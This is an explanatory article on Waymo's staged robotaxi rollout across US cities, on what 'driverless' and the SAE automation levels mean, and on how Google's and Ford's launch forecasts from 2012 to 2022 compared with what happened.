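# Waymo's timeline for driverless cars and its city-by-city rollout

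## What it means for a driverless taxi service to open

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and that passengers hail through an app. Some robotaxis have an employee behind the wheel who can take over, while others carry only passengers. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, was giving rides without a driver in 14 cities by September 2026, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). By then, carmakers and technology companies had spent more than a decade predicting when driverless cars would arrive. Those forecasts are hard to judge because a driverless taxi service does not open on a single day, and people who ask when such cars will arrive may have different events in mind.

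Waymo began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project. Its first goal, by Waymo's account, was to drive ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes in Toyota Priuses. In December 2016 the project took the name Waymo and became a separate subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Becher reports in *What Is Waymo?* that outside investors joined a $16 billion funding round in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and that Alphabet remained the majority investor. Waymo develops the sensors, computers and software, which it calls the Waymo Driver, and fits them to vehicles from other manufacturers.

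### Who is driving, and within what limits

A driverless car, in the strict sense, has no human in it who is responsible for driving. A car that steers itself through an entire trip is still not driverless if it carries a safety driver, an employee who sits in the driver's seat, watches the system and can take over. Without a safety driver, a software mistake that a takeover could have corrected may cause a crash. Waymo calls its safety drivers "autonomous specialists" and calls a trip without one "rider-only" or "fully autonomous". It uses the latter term somewhat loosely, though. Waymo's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes the cars as fully autonomous and explains that this means an empty driver's seat "on most occasions".

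Other people's usage is even looser. SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the standard definitions for the field, and it avoids the words "autonomous" and "self-driving" in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It notes that people apply "self-driving" to cars with no driver present, to cars in which no occupant is doing the driving, and to cars that automate any part of the task. Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* in June 2016. He blamed marketers, who word their publicity to allow many readings, and journalists, who have reason to prefer the most optimistic one. Ten years later, when Waymo began carrying passengers in Dallas, CBS News described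 an Uber service already running there as another "driverless" option. Uber had started that service in early December 2025 with human operators on board.

People may still help with a trip when the driver's seat is empty. In remote assistance, staff outside the car help it with a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In another example, the assistant plots a path around unannounced roadworks. In both cases, the car does all the steering and braking. Remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time, is different, and SAE does not count it as automation.

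Waymo's remote assistants became a political issue in February 2026, when its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a congressional hearing that some of them work in the Philippines. According to Becher, he said they assist the cars but do not control them. Much of the reaction treated his testimony as a confession, but The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* points out that Waymo had never hidden the practice. If Peña's description is right, the cars are driverless by SAE's definitions. How often the cars need help is a separate question that affects how cheaply a company can add cars and cities.

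A driverless taxi can drive itself only under certain operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and hours that its developer, and in some states a regulator, has approved. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. They must all hold at once. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. In California, the conditions are recorded in an official document. In a January 2024 filing, Waymo (2024) included a statement and map of the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved. Operating conditions can narrow as well as widen. In May 2026, Waymo suspended or restricted some of its operations after its cars encountered flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio, as Engadget recounts in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

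The service area is the mapped zone within which passengers can start and end a trip. In San Antonio it covered a little over 60 square miles when the first riders got in, and the cars used only surface streets, not highways or interstates, according to KSAT's *Waymo's driverless cars begin limited service in San Antonio for invited riders* (2026). The edge of the zone does not necessarily mark the limit of what the software can do. A company may test on roads where it does not yet sell rides, and SAE International observes that manufacturers also set limits for business reasons such as revenue potential and managing risk.

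SAE's scale of automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and the forecasts of the past decade mostly concern the top two levels. Up to Level 2, a human drives with varying amounts of help. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its operating conditions, and if a part fails or the car reaches the limit of those conditions, it brings the car to a safe stop without human help. A Waymo taxi crossing downtown San Antonio with nobody in the front is an example. No car on sale has a Level 5 system, which would have no limits of place, hour or weather beyond those that stop a competent human. Such a car could take its owner from any address in the country to any other, on a dirt road or through an ordinary snowfall, and would pull over only for something like a white-out.

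The levels do not measure skill. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades because their surroundings are so simple. Engadget explains that Waymo stays at Level 4 for as long as any defined boundary remains, so learning to drive in snow or adding another ten cities would not move it up the scale. A company could grow from one suburb to every large city in the United States without changing level, so stages are more useful than levels for following a rollout.

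### The stages of an opening

Waymo's spokesman Chris Bonelli described the early stages for Minneapolis in Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025), and the company's announcements for other cities supply the later ones. The usual order in one city is this:

1. Employees drive the cars by hand to map the streets and collect data on local roads.
2. The cars drive themselves with a safety driver in the seat. Waymo compares their performance with an established baseline and adjusts the software where local roads require it, a procedure it outlines in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025).
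3. The safety driver leaves, and the cars drive with nobody at the wheel.
4. Employees take driverless rides.
5. Members of the public ride by invitation, a group at a time, from a list of people who have signed up.
6. Anyone may download the app and hail a ride. This is the public opening.
7. The company enlarges the service area and adds freeways and airports, which it tests before it offers them to passengers.

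The steps do not always come in the same order. Waymo (2022) said employees in downtown Phoenix would hail their first trips with specialists still behind the wheel, but the company planned to start employee rides without specialists in four cities it was preparing in the summer of 2026. Airport and freeway service does not always come last, or after a predictable interval. Becher dates the first airport trips in San Antonio to March 2026, when riders there still needed an invitation. In Phoenix, anyone could hail a driverless Waymo from 2020, but the public had to wait until November 2025 for a driverless ride on a freeway.

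Dallas illustrates the timing of these stages. In July 2025, Waymo announced that it was "coming to Dallas in 2026" (*Introducing our next city*, 2025). It had already begun testing there with safety drivers (Dallas Innovates, *Waymo Robotaxis To Go Fully Autonomous in Dallas in ‘Coming Weeks’*), and Axios reported in November that employees had spent several months driving the cars around the city to map it (*Waymo's driverless cars to hit Dallas roads soon*, 2025). Waymo removed the safety drivers in December (Ashraf, *Waymo Goes Fully Driverless In Houston And Dallas*, 2025). The Dallas Observer expected employees to be the first passengers. On 24 February 2026, Waymo began admitting public riders by invitation in Dallas and three other cities, and promised to open the service to everyone later in the year (*Ready to Ride*, 2026). It did so in Dallas on 4 August, after nearly 150,000 people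 had come off the waiting list (*From the road*, 2026). At that point, it was still testing at the terminals of Love Field, the city's airport, and had not begun driverless tests on the freeways.

Dallas Innovates' *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxi Service in Dallas* used "launches" for the February opening. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Dallas* (2026) used it for the August one, and remarked that Waymo seems to be constantly entering new cities partly because it announces each of them several times. Neither outlet was wrong. An engineer might reasonably date the launch to December 2025, when the cars first drove with nobody at the wheel, while a traveller who wanted a ride to Love Field had no launch date yet. Waymo's forecast, "in 2026", was loose enough to be correct whether one counted the February or the August opening. If the company had promised a Dallas launch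 by the spring, whether it kept that promise would depend on which stage one counted.

The gap between the first invited riders and the public opening also varies a good deal. Orlando and San Antonio took their first riders on the same day as Dallas. The gap lasted seven weeks in Orlando. In San Antonio it lasted almost eight months, until 14 October, the same day that San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone after only six weeks, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). A count of cities therefore needs a stated rule for which ones to include. Waymo's figure of 14 in September 2026 included places where passengers still needed an invitation, among them Denver, whose launch Axios had called official in *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026).

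### Four meanings of arrival

Like the opening of a service in one city, the arrival of driverless cars can mean different events. It can mean the first driverless ride, the first service open to the public, service in most large cities, or driverless cars doing a large share of all driving. These events may be decades apart. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in March 2016 that the cars were perhaps three years away and perhaps thirty. A range that wide makes more sense when the events are considered separately.

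Waymo dates the first driverless ride on public roads to 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The ride was a demonstration, and the public could not order one.

Waymo's public service could plausibly be dated to 2018, when it opened commercial ride-hailing around Phoenix, or to October 2020, when it extended driverless rides to the general public. It first carried passengers there without a specialist behind the wheel in the summer of 2019. The 2019 and 2020 dates come from the *Autonomous Driving FAQ*, a public-education page about Waymo's cars from Let's Talk Autonomous Driving. The page answers "When are autonomous vehicles coming?" with a list of completed stages and no forecast. Waymo's page of frequently asked questions likewise gives no date for when the service will reach a reader's city,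 but it offers a sign-up form.

Waymo had not opened service in most large cities by the autumn of 2026. Its 14 cities did not include New York or Chicago, and it had announced only in February that it would start mapping Chicago's roads.

Driverless cars are much further from doing a large share of all driving. By September 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 270 million autonomous miles, according to the company. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles every year, so Waymo's total was less than 0.01% of one year's traffic. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether driverless cars have arrived, depending on whether they judge by the service in central Phoenix or by national transport statistics.

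Shladover's 2016 article in Scientific American shows the value of keeping such questions separate. He expected Level 4 within a decade but did not expect Level 5 until 2075, forecasts that could seem contradictory if the levels were not distinguished. He thought Level 4 would most likely take the form of a system for privately owned cars on designated stretches of freeway, along with self-parking garages and slow campus shuttles. Level 4 cars did arrive on time, but as taxis on ordinary city streets, and freeway service followed years later.

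## Google's forecasts from 2012 to 2016

Before Urmson offered his range of three to thirty years, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had given a date for driverless cars. On 25 September 2012, Governor Jerry Brown of California rode to Google's headquarters in Mountain View in a self-driving Toyota Prius to sign a law on testing such cars. Asked there when everyday people would get to use them, Brin began, "You can count on one hand the number of years."

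Accounts differ on what Brin said next. The Mountain View Voice, the local newspaper, quoted him as saying "before people will be able to experience this". *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself*, a fuller news report, has "ordinary people" instead of "people". Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported for the Associated Press that Brin expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade, which is twice as long. Brin may have made both remarks, since people can experience a car years before anyone can buy one. Neither remark supports eTeknix's headline, *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google*.

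Brin had hedged a moment earlier, saying he was reluctant to "overpromise". He hoped to let more employees test the cars within a year and the public use them "within several years after that". His answer could also have come true with a person still in the driver's seat. The new law required a licensed driver at the wheel, and the 2012 software still handed control back in construction zones. Google's cars had covered about 300,000 miles on the road, but the most they had driven without someone having to step in for safety was about 50,000 miles, which Brin said was not good enough.

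The five years would end in 2017, and Google kept to that date for some time. Pritchard (2014), in *Google*, an Associated Press report from April of that year, wrote that the company was not revising it. Urmson told him that 2017 was "a pretty great time frame" for people living near Google's headquarters to get access to the technology, though he left open what form it would take. The forecast therefore already named a location two years before the talk in Austin. It also still included a human driver, who in the first versions would have to take over if the computer failed. The cars had driven themselves about 700,000 miles by then, but only a little over 10,000 of those were on city streets, and they needed help with turning right on red and with rain and fog. David Alexander, an analyst at Navigant Research, expected nothing on sale until 2025. The public opening in Phoenix, in October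 2020, fell roughly midway between his date and Google's.

In January 2015 Urmson widened his estimate slightly, telling reporters in Detroit that he expected real people to be using the cars on public roads in two to five years. Claims Journal's *Google Expects Driverless Cars on Public Roads in 2 to 5 Years* (2015) reports that he meant test vehicles from which Google would still be collecting data, and that he would not give a date for widespread use. The World Economic Forum's *The move to a driverless future* (2015) gave the same years, 2017 to 2020, for the start of commercialisation rather than for testing.

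### The son's driving licence

Urmson made his best-known forecast of 2015 at the TED conference in Vancouver that March. In *How a driverless car sees the road*, he said it was hard to say how soon the cars would come out, but that his elder son, then 11, would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years. "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," he said, and the audience laughed. He had told Pritchard much the same a year earlier, and he repeated it that autumn to journalists who had come to ride in the prototypes. The boy was 12 by then, and Levin (2015), writing for Fortune in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*, took Urmson's answer to mean that people would be able to buy a driverless car within four years.

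Urmson called it a goal and said it partly as a joke, but ITPro's *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020* turned it into a prediction. Taken literally, the goal, which had a deadline in the autumn of 2019, was also far more ambitious than the 2017 target. A few people near Mountain View could have had access to a driverless car while every teenager in the town still learned to drive. A 16-year-old would have no use for a licence only if the cars could take him nearly everywhere he wanted to go, at any hour and in any weather, at a price his family would pay.

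### "A bit of both"

Urmson gave his range on Friday 11 March 2016 at South by Southwest, an annual technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. He said that anyone who read the papers would see that driverless cars were maybe three years away and maybe thirty, and "honestly, it's a bit of both". The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016) has the fullest wording of his answer. He seems to have prepared it, since the festival's description of the session, SXSW's *Google Self-Driving Car Project* (2016), included the question of how the cars could be both three and 30 years away.

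So the two numbers came from press coverage, and Urmson adopted them without saying what would happen in three years or in thirty. He explained some of this in the rest of the talk. Fox Business' *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW* took three years as the earliest date for some individuals, emphasizing "some". Urmson said the technology might come first to places "where the weather is good, where the roads are easy to drive", then move to increasingly challenging locations once Google had confidence there. He also set a condition without a date. The Next Web's *Google's self-driving car for purchase?* (2016) quotes him as saying that Google would want the car to be "better than human drivers" when it came out.

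Urmson meant that the cars would be released place by place, but some reporters took him to mean feature by feature. *Google Self-Driving Car's Chris Urmson* (Guarino) explained "both" as a gradual rollout of autonomous features. *Google's bus crash is changing the conversation around self-driving cars* (Statt, 2016) quoted Urmson's remark that the technology was "almost certainly going to come out incrementally" and added that the process had begun with Tesla's Autopilot and other driver-assistance systems. That reading is hard to reconcile with Urmson's TED talk a year earlier, in which he compared the hope that driver assistance would improve step by step into self-driving with the hope that someone who practised jumping would one day fly.

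Statt also linked the modest tone of the festival to a crash. On 14 February, a Google Lexus had pulled out in front of a city bus in Mountain View at about two miles per hour, causing the first collision for which the company accepted responsibility. According to *Google at SXSW* (Korosec, 2016), Google then ran about 3,500 hours of tests to prevent a repeat. The crash may have affected how Urmson spoke, but he had perhaps settled on the range before it happened. The festival's description of the session gave the fleet's mileage as 1.3 million, and Urmson gave it as 1.4 million four days after the talk. The cars were covering somewhat more than 10,000 miles a week, so the description was probably written several weeks earlier, though rounding makes this estimate rough.

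Lee Gomes, who covered the talk for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, wrote that Urmson had "for the first time told a different story" about both the delivery date and the abilities of the first cars. A blogger reproduced the passage in *Google Self-Driving Car Will Be Ready Soon for Some* (2016). According to the magazine's later summary of his story in *Self-Driving Tech On Parade in San Francisco*, Google had stopped predicting full autonomy within five years and now spoke of five to 30 years, depending on driving conditions. Google had not mentioned 30 years in public before, but the geographical limit was less new than Gomes suggested, since in 2014 Urmson had already confined the 2017 date to the neighbourhood of Google's offices.

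### Why snow was harder than rain

The argument for starting in sunny places depended on how the cars found their way. In his TED talk, Urmson explained that the car first locates itself by aligning a stored map with its sensor data. It then adds the other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians it detects, predicts what each will do next, and chooses a path and a speed. An error in the first step carries over into all the later ones.

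Snow interferes with that first step because it buries kerbs and lane markings and piles up in banks where the map shows open road. Better sensors alone would not have fixed that mismatch. "The map we use doesn't work when the world changes," Urmson said in Austin, according to Gizmodo's *What Google's Self-Driving Car Team Learned From Hitting That Bus*. Slippery roads were a smaller worry, since Gizmodo reported that the cars already handled poor traction and steering better than people do. Rain and fog were a separate problem, which Pritchard had attributed to the need for more sophisticated sensors.

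Google chose its test cities partly for these differences. When it put its prototypes on the streets of Mountain View in 2015, the team was already looking for a place outside drought-stricken California to test in rain, and for hills just to the north, according to Nextgov's *Google's New Self-Driving Car Is About to Hit the Streets* (2015). By the time of the Austin talk, it was also testing in Austin and in Kirkland, a suburb of Seattle. Fox Business called Mountain View and Austin an engineer's dream, with no snow and little rain, and contrasted them with Kirkland, where the cars were exposed to all of the elements. This overstates the difference somewhat, because Austin gets nearly as much rain in a year as Seattle, but in fewer and heavier storms. Gizmodo noted that snow was the one condition the cars had not really encountered. Urmson's figure of thirty years therefore covered conditions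 in which Google had very little experience, and it should not be read as the result of a calculation.

### Freeways first

A Gizmodo report may explain the phrase "roads that are easy to drive." It said Urmson expected the technology to reach the public in the order Google had developed it, first on freeways, then on boulevards, then on busy city streets. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and no other account of the talk includes it.

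Google had good reasons to develop the software for freeways before city streets. A freeway has no pedestrians, cyclists or blind corners, and the system Google started with in 2009 needed little more than the position of its own car and of the vehicles around it. Urmson called freeways a "simpler problem" than city streets in an interview with the Rockefeller Foundation, whose article adds that a mistake at high speed may have much worse consequences. That risk matters much more once there is no safety driver watching, so the easiest roads for the software were not necessarily the safest place to begin without a human. Google's newest cars, the small prototypes, could not have begun on freeways anyway, because they drove at no more than 25 miles per hour, as the US Department of Transportation noted in the Volpe Center's *Realizing Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016). Waymo eventually offered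 the public rides on city streets years before it offered them on freeways.

### The testimony to the Senate

Four days after the Austin talk, Urmson testified before the Senate's commerce committee. *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (2016) lists 33 prototypes and 23 modified Lexus SUVs. The fleet had driven 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 17 minor crashes over seven years, most of them the fault of other drivers. Every car carried a test driver. Google had designed the prototypes to have no steering wheel or pedals, but temporarily fitted removable ones so that the test drivers could take over.

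Urmson also explained why Google had given up on driver assistance. From 2011 to 2013 the team had worked on a system for highways. An employee drove to the freeway, switched the system on and watched it until the exit. In 2013 Google lent such cars to 100 employees from outside the project, gave them two hours of training, and told them to pay attention. They loved the cars but stopped watching the road. In his TED talk Urmson described one man who noticed that his phone was running low and turned round twice, first to get a laptop from his bag and then a cable, so that he could charge the phone while the car was going 65 miles per hour. Urmson also told the senators about a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study in which people in partly automated cars took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control, during which a car at 65 miles per hour travels about three-tenths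 of a mile.

Google concluded in 2013 that its cars would have to do all the driving. Urmson called this Level 4, which was the top grade on a scale that the federal road-safety agency had published that year. In his TED talk, he said that human drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once in 100,000 miles, and that a self-driving system makes about 1,000 decisions per mile. To match human drivers, the system could make only roughly one crash-causing decision in 100 million.

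Google's 2013 decision to rule out driver assistance helps explain the range Urmson gave in 2016. A company that sells driver assistance can release it across the whole country early, because the driver makes up for whatever the software cannot do. Without a driver to do this, Google had to restrict where and when the car would drive if it wanted to release anything before the software could handle every road and all weather. Brin's date of 2017 fitted the earlier plan much better.

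Urmson gave the senators no date. He said that in the coming years Google wanted to drive in other cities that could teach it about "different types of challenging weather and terrain", and to run pilot programmes to learn how people would use the cars. He spent much of his testimony on the law. California had published draft rules in December 2015 that excluded fully self-driving cars, and legislators in 23 states had introduced 53 bills in two years. In Austin he had said that the largest obstacle was technical, but the draft rules would have kept even capable driverless cars off the sunny streets around Google's offices.

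### The objection to release by region

The blogger who reproduced Gomes's report thought regional weather was a random basis for releasing a product. He asked whether the owner would need a second, ordinary car for rainy days, and whether a car caught in a storm would stop for safety and leave its passengers in the middle of nowhere. "Who would buy a self-driving model with such obvious flaws?" he wrote. The only solution he could think of was for Google to subsidise the car heavily as a household's second vehicle while it gathered data. In IEEE Spectrum's later article, Nidhi Kalra, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, asked what would happen when a car with no steering wheel met a situation it could not handle, and whether the passengers would "just sit there".

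This is a convincing argument against selling such cars to households, and Google had given people reason to expect that it would. In Austin, Urmson discussed what the average buyer might pay, though a year earlier he had told reporters that the company did not yet know how it would make money on the cars. But people could use the cars without buying them. Brin had mentioned in 2012 that a car could drop off one passenger and go to fetch another. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes Urmson, who by 2019 thought that in city centres the technology was much more likely to be a shared service that "people get on and get off", like a more convenient bus or taxi. A taxi passenger pays for a single trip. If the company keeps its cars in during a storm, the passenger can take a bus or drive, and has not bought a car that works only in fine weather.

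Sharing the cars does not fully resolve the objection. A flash flood can still catch a taxi halfway through a trip, and Kalra's passengers would still be waiting inside until the company's staff helped. Bad weather also still costs money, although the operator now bears that cost, because a fleet earns nothing on days when snow keeps it idle. The loss is minor in Phoenix but serious in Minneapolis.

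### Urmson's forecast of 2019

Urmson left Google in 2016 and later founded Aurora, which develops self-driving software for other companies' vehicles. He continued to forecast a gradual rollout. Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?* describes a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University in which he expected services in certain communities within five years. In April 2019, in The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, he predicted small deployments within five years and then a gradual expansion over the next 30 to 50.

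He gave the most specific version that June, in Slate's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* (2019). He expected driverless cars to start appearing in a handful of American cities and towns in about five to 10 years, and to be everywhere in about 30 to 50 years. Within the first five years, he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles, enough to prove that the technology worked and to learn how customers wanted to use it. One blogger, in *Driverless Vehicles and Driving Jobs* (2019), calculated that the nearer forecast meant 2024 to 2029 and was stunned that the farther one reached 2069.

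Both ends of the forecast were now later than in the 2016 talk in Austin, where three to thirty years had meant 2019 to 2046. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noted the gap between "30 to 50 years" and Urmson's earlier hope for his son. The early end of the 2016 range was not far off, however, as Waymo gave passengers their first driverless rides in Phoenix in the summer of 2019, a few months after the three years were up. The Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* pointed out that Waymo's service there that year covered only part of the city, admitted only approved users and generally had a safety driver on board.

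The 2019 forecast was more useful than its predecessor because Urmson said what he expected at both the near and far ends of his timeline. He gave five to 10 years for reaching a handful of cities, and Waymo alone had 14 in September 2026, a little over seven years later. The far end of the forecast cannot be tested before 2049.

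## Ford's promise of a driverless car in 2021

On 16 August 2016, five months after Urmson gave his range of three to thirty years, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, announced in Palo Alto, California, that the company would put a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" into commercial use in 2021. According to the press release, which Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reproduces, the vehicle would work in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service and would have no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal.

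Raj Nair, Ford's chief technical officer, thought driverless cars would cost too much at first to sell to consumers. He did not expect to offer them one until 2025 or later, according to *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021* (Sage and Lienert, 2016).

Ford gave no figure for "high-volume", named no city and had not decided whether to run the service itself. In *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021*, Korosec (2016) reports that Fields gave one hint about the vehicle's appearance, saying "It will have four wheels." Ford expected to have about 30 self-driving test cars on the road by the end of 2016 and 90 a year later. Nair acknowledged that a lot of engineering remained.

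### A fixed year and a restricted area

Ford had promised Level 4, not Level 5, so its promise had limits, although the press release did not list them. Nair described some to analysts at IHS Automotive, a market research firm. The car would be geo-fenced, meaning it would stay inside a boundary drawn on a map, and would run only in weather that suited its sensors. Ford had already shown a test car driving in snow, but Nair ruled out areas with heavy snowfall. Ford later included the geographic limit on its website, promising a vehicle by 2021 that would operate "within geo-fenced areas".

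Ford's plan was similar to the one Urmson had described in Austin. Both companies meant to begin in mild weather, in places they chose. Ford set a date without saying where it would start, unlike Urmson, who had said which places would come first but gave no date.

A company can promise both a launch year and a restricted area, and the restriction should make the year easier to meet. Ford could have kept most of its promise by operating in a few square miles of one sunny suburb. The hard part was deploying the cars in "high-volume" numbers. A small zone needs few cars, and Ford could not have sold the surplus to ordinary drivers if the cars had no steering wheels. To justify a production line, it would have needed large zones or many cities ready at about the same time.

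Ford had also ruled out an intermediate product. Like Google, it had concluded that a person who is only supervising a car cannot take over reliably. "We abandoned the stepping-stone approach," Nair said (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, Associated Press). Dillon Blake of Runzheimer, a transport consultancy, told Durbin that a company working in steps can adjust along the way, whereas Ford's approach was "like going 'all in' in Vegas". Blake meant steps in what the car can do. A company can skip those and still open one district at a time, as Waymo later did, but Ford announced no geographic steps either.

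### Why carmakers named years

A carmaker has to settle a new model's design, suppliers and factory years before it sells the first one, so any plan for a new vehicle includes a target year. Ford's driverless car needed more lead time than most. Its head of research, Ken Washington, told IHS Automotive that the company was developing a platform with backup systems for functions such as braking and steering, since nobody on board could take over if one failed. The car also depended on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and was then very expensive. Ford and the Chinese search company Baidu each invested $75 million in the lidar maker Velodyne to help it quickly mass-produce a cheaper sensor. A supplier would want to know when orders were coming before deciding whether to build that capacity.

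When Sage and Lienert asked about the many undecided details, Washington said it was also important to signal that Ford intended to win: "We're saying to partners, we are the winning partner." Ford was also trying to double its Palo Alto staff of about 130 by the end of 2017, and engineers who could have worked at Google had some reason to ask when Ford's car would appear.

Ford had to give investors a reason to accept years of spending. Fields told Korosec that Ford had nearly 6% of a $2.3 trillion market in selling, financing and repairing cars, but had not entered a $5.4 trillion market in services such as ride-hailing. He expected that removing the driver would lower the cost of a ride "by five or tenfold". Setting a date let analysts include this in their financial forecasts instead of treating it as a distant prospect. Ford's share price changed little that day, falling nine cents.

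Ford's rivals were also naming dates. BMW, the chipmaker Intel and the camera company Mobileye had announced in July 2016 that they would put an autonomous car with a steering wheel on the road by 2021. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* gives the same year for Volvo. Fields said Ford was "not in a race to be first", but a carmaker that gave no date, or a later one, would have seemed behind. The companies' agreement on 2021 was probably weaker evidence that the technology would be ready than independent forecasts would have been, because each company had a commercial reason to match the others.

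### Lyft, Nissan and a warning from Toyota

In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made a bolder forecast than Ford, which had promised only that a service would exist. He wrote that within five years a fully autonomous fleet "will provide the majority of Lyft rides across the country", according to IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*. He also expected private car ownership to end in large cities by 2025.

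According to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016), Zimmer thought cars would drive themselves on fixed routes as early as 2017 and on changeable routes, at under 25 miles per hour, as soon as 2018. But he tied each stage to a year rather than to a condition the cars had to meet first. Lyft was testing cars with General Motors in San Francisco and Phoenix at the time. Five years later, human drivers still gave nearly all of Lyft's rides, and the company had sold its self-driving division to a subsidiary of Toyota.

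Nissan had set an earlier date than Ford, announcing in August 2013 that it would have commercially viable autonomous driving in several models by 2020. By then it was selling a Level 2 system, on SAE's scale, in Japan that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways if they kept watching the road. Nobody could buy a Nissan that drove itself without supervision, though the company could present the system as progress towards its goal.

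Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, gave the best-known warning against such optimism. In January 2017, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, he said that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to Level 5. He was right, and no company has reached Level 5 since. Ford had promised Level 4 inside a boundary, so Pratt's statement did not contradict its promise. But Ford had used the words "fully autonomous", which encouraged people to expect a car that could go anywhere, and those people would have heard a contradiction.

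In May 2017 Ford replaced Fields with Jim Hackett, who had been running its self-driving unit. Hackett was reviewing the company's plans and was certainly less enthusiastic than his predecessor. In August he told an interviewer that a vehicle able to drive "anywhere, anytime, in any circumstance, cold, rain" would take longer than 2021. He was ruling out Level 5 by that date, but the same confusion arose when Meyer (2017), in *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline*, took this as a retreat from the promise. Ford still planned to start its service in 2021 when Sherman (2018) wrote about it fifteen months later in *Ford Plans a Self-Driving Service*.

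### Argo AI and the delay

In August 2016 Ford told IHS Automotive that it would develop the driving software itself. Six months later it gave most of that work to Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up led by Bryan Salesky, formerly of Google's self-driving project, and Peter Rander, formerly of Uber's. Ford (2017) announced that it would invest $1 billion in Argo over five years. Argo would absorb Ford's software team and build the "virtual driver" for the 2021 vehicle, while Ford would design and manufacture the car. Ford became the majority owner but gave Argo's employees a large stake, which helped Argo compete with technology companies for staff. Ford told shareholders that the spending matched a plan it had presented at an investor day the previous September, so it had by then budgeted for the 2021 date.

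Ford worked on the business and the technology separately, and planned to combine them in the commercial launch. It ran trials with Walmart, Domino's and the delivery company Postmates to learn what customers would want, while its engineers tested the cars. By November 2018 a self-driving Ford Fusion had been on the streets of Miami for nine months.

Hackett lowered expectations again in April 2019, at the Detroit Economic Club. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," he said. His "we" could mean Ford or the whole industry. He kept the 2021 date but said the first car's applications would be "narrow, what we call geo-fenced, because the problem is so complex", according to Naughton, who covered the speech. Nair had mentioned the geo-fence on the day of the original announcement in 2016, when Ford presented the limited area as a detail of a mass-market product. Hackett now gave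 it as the reason to expect little at first.

On 28 April 2020, Ford moved the launch to 2022. It blamed the pandemic and said it needed time to study how customers' behaviour would change. Fox Business' *Ford delays autonomous vehicle service to 2022* reports that the division containing the self-driving programme lost $368 million in the quarter, out of a total loss of $2 billion. The pandemic was an obstacle for a business that puts strangers in shared cars, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Hackett had said a year earlier that the technical problem was harder than expected.

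In December 2021, Lyft began offering some passengers in Miami rides in a small number of Fords fitted with Argo's system. The cars had steering wheels and safety drivers. In May 2022, Argo removed the safety drivers from some of its cars in Miami and Austin. Those cars carried employees and were not yet open to the public.

### The closure of Argo AI

On 26 October 2022, Ford announced that it was closing Argo. Ford and Volkswagen by then held equal stakes and together owned most of the company. Ford said in its statement, which Just Auto covered, that it had expected to bring Level 4 technology "broadly to market by 2021". It wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion, which pushed it to a net loss of $827 million for the quarter.

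Jim Farley, Hackett's successor, gave analysts Ford's reasons that day, according to the transcript of Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). He said companies had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4 and that nobody had yet "defined a profitable business model at scale". John Lawler, the chief financial officer, estimated that a meaningful business was more than five years away, which meant late 2027 at the earliest, six years after the original date.

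Beyond the cost of software, Farley listed depots, detailed maps of every area and an enormous fleet. He added that a company would also need human-driven cars to fill in, because bad weather still stopped the self-driving ones. Doug Field, Ford's head of technology, said that the lasers and radars on self-driving cars could not be made in high volumes at affordable prices, according to AP's *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*. Ford had invested in Velodyne six years earlier to solve that problem.

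Ford moved the money, and several hundred of Argo's engineers, to driver assistance. Farley's new goal was a Level 3 system that would let owners take their eyes off the road on highways but require them to take over when asked. Ford had refused to build such a system in 2016 because Nair's engineers could not find a way to keep drivers ready. Field now described the moment when the driver hands over or takes back control as "a huge opportunity" for Ford. The system was commercially attractive because Ford could sell it in cars it was already making, to customers all over the country.

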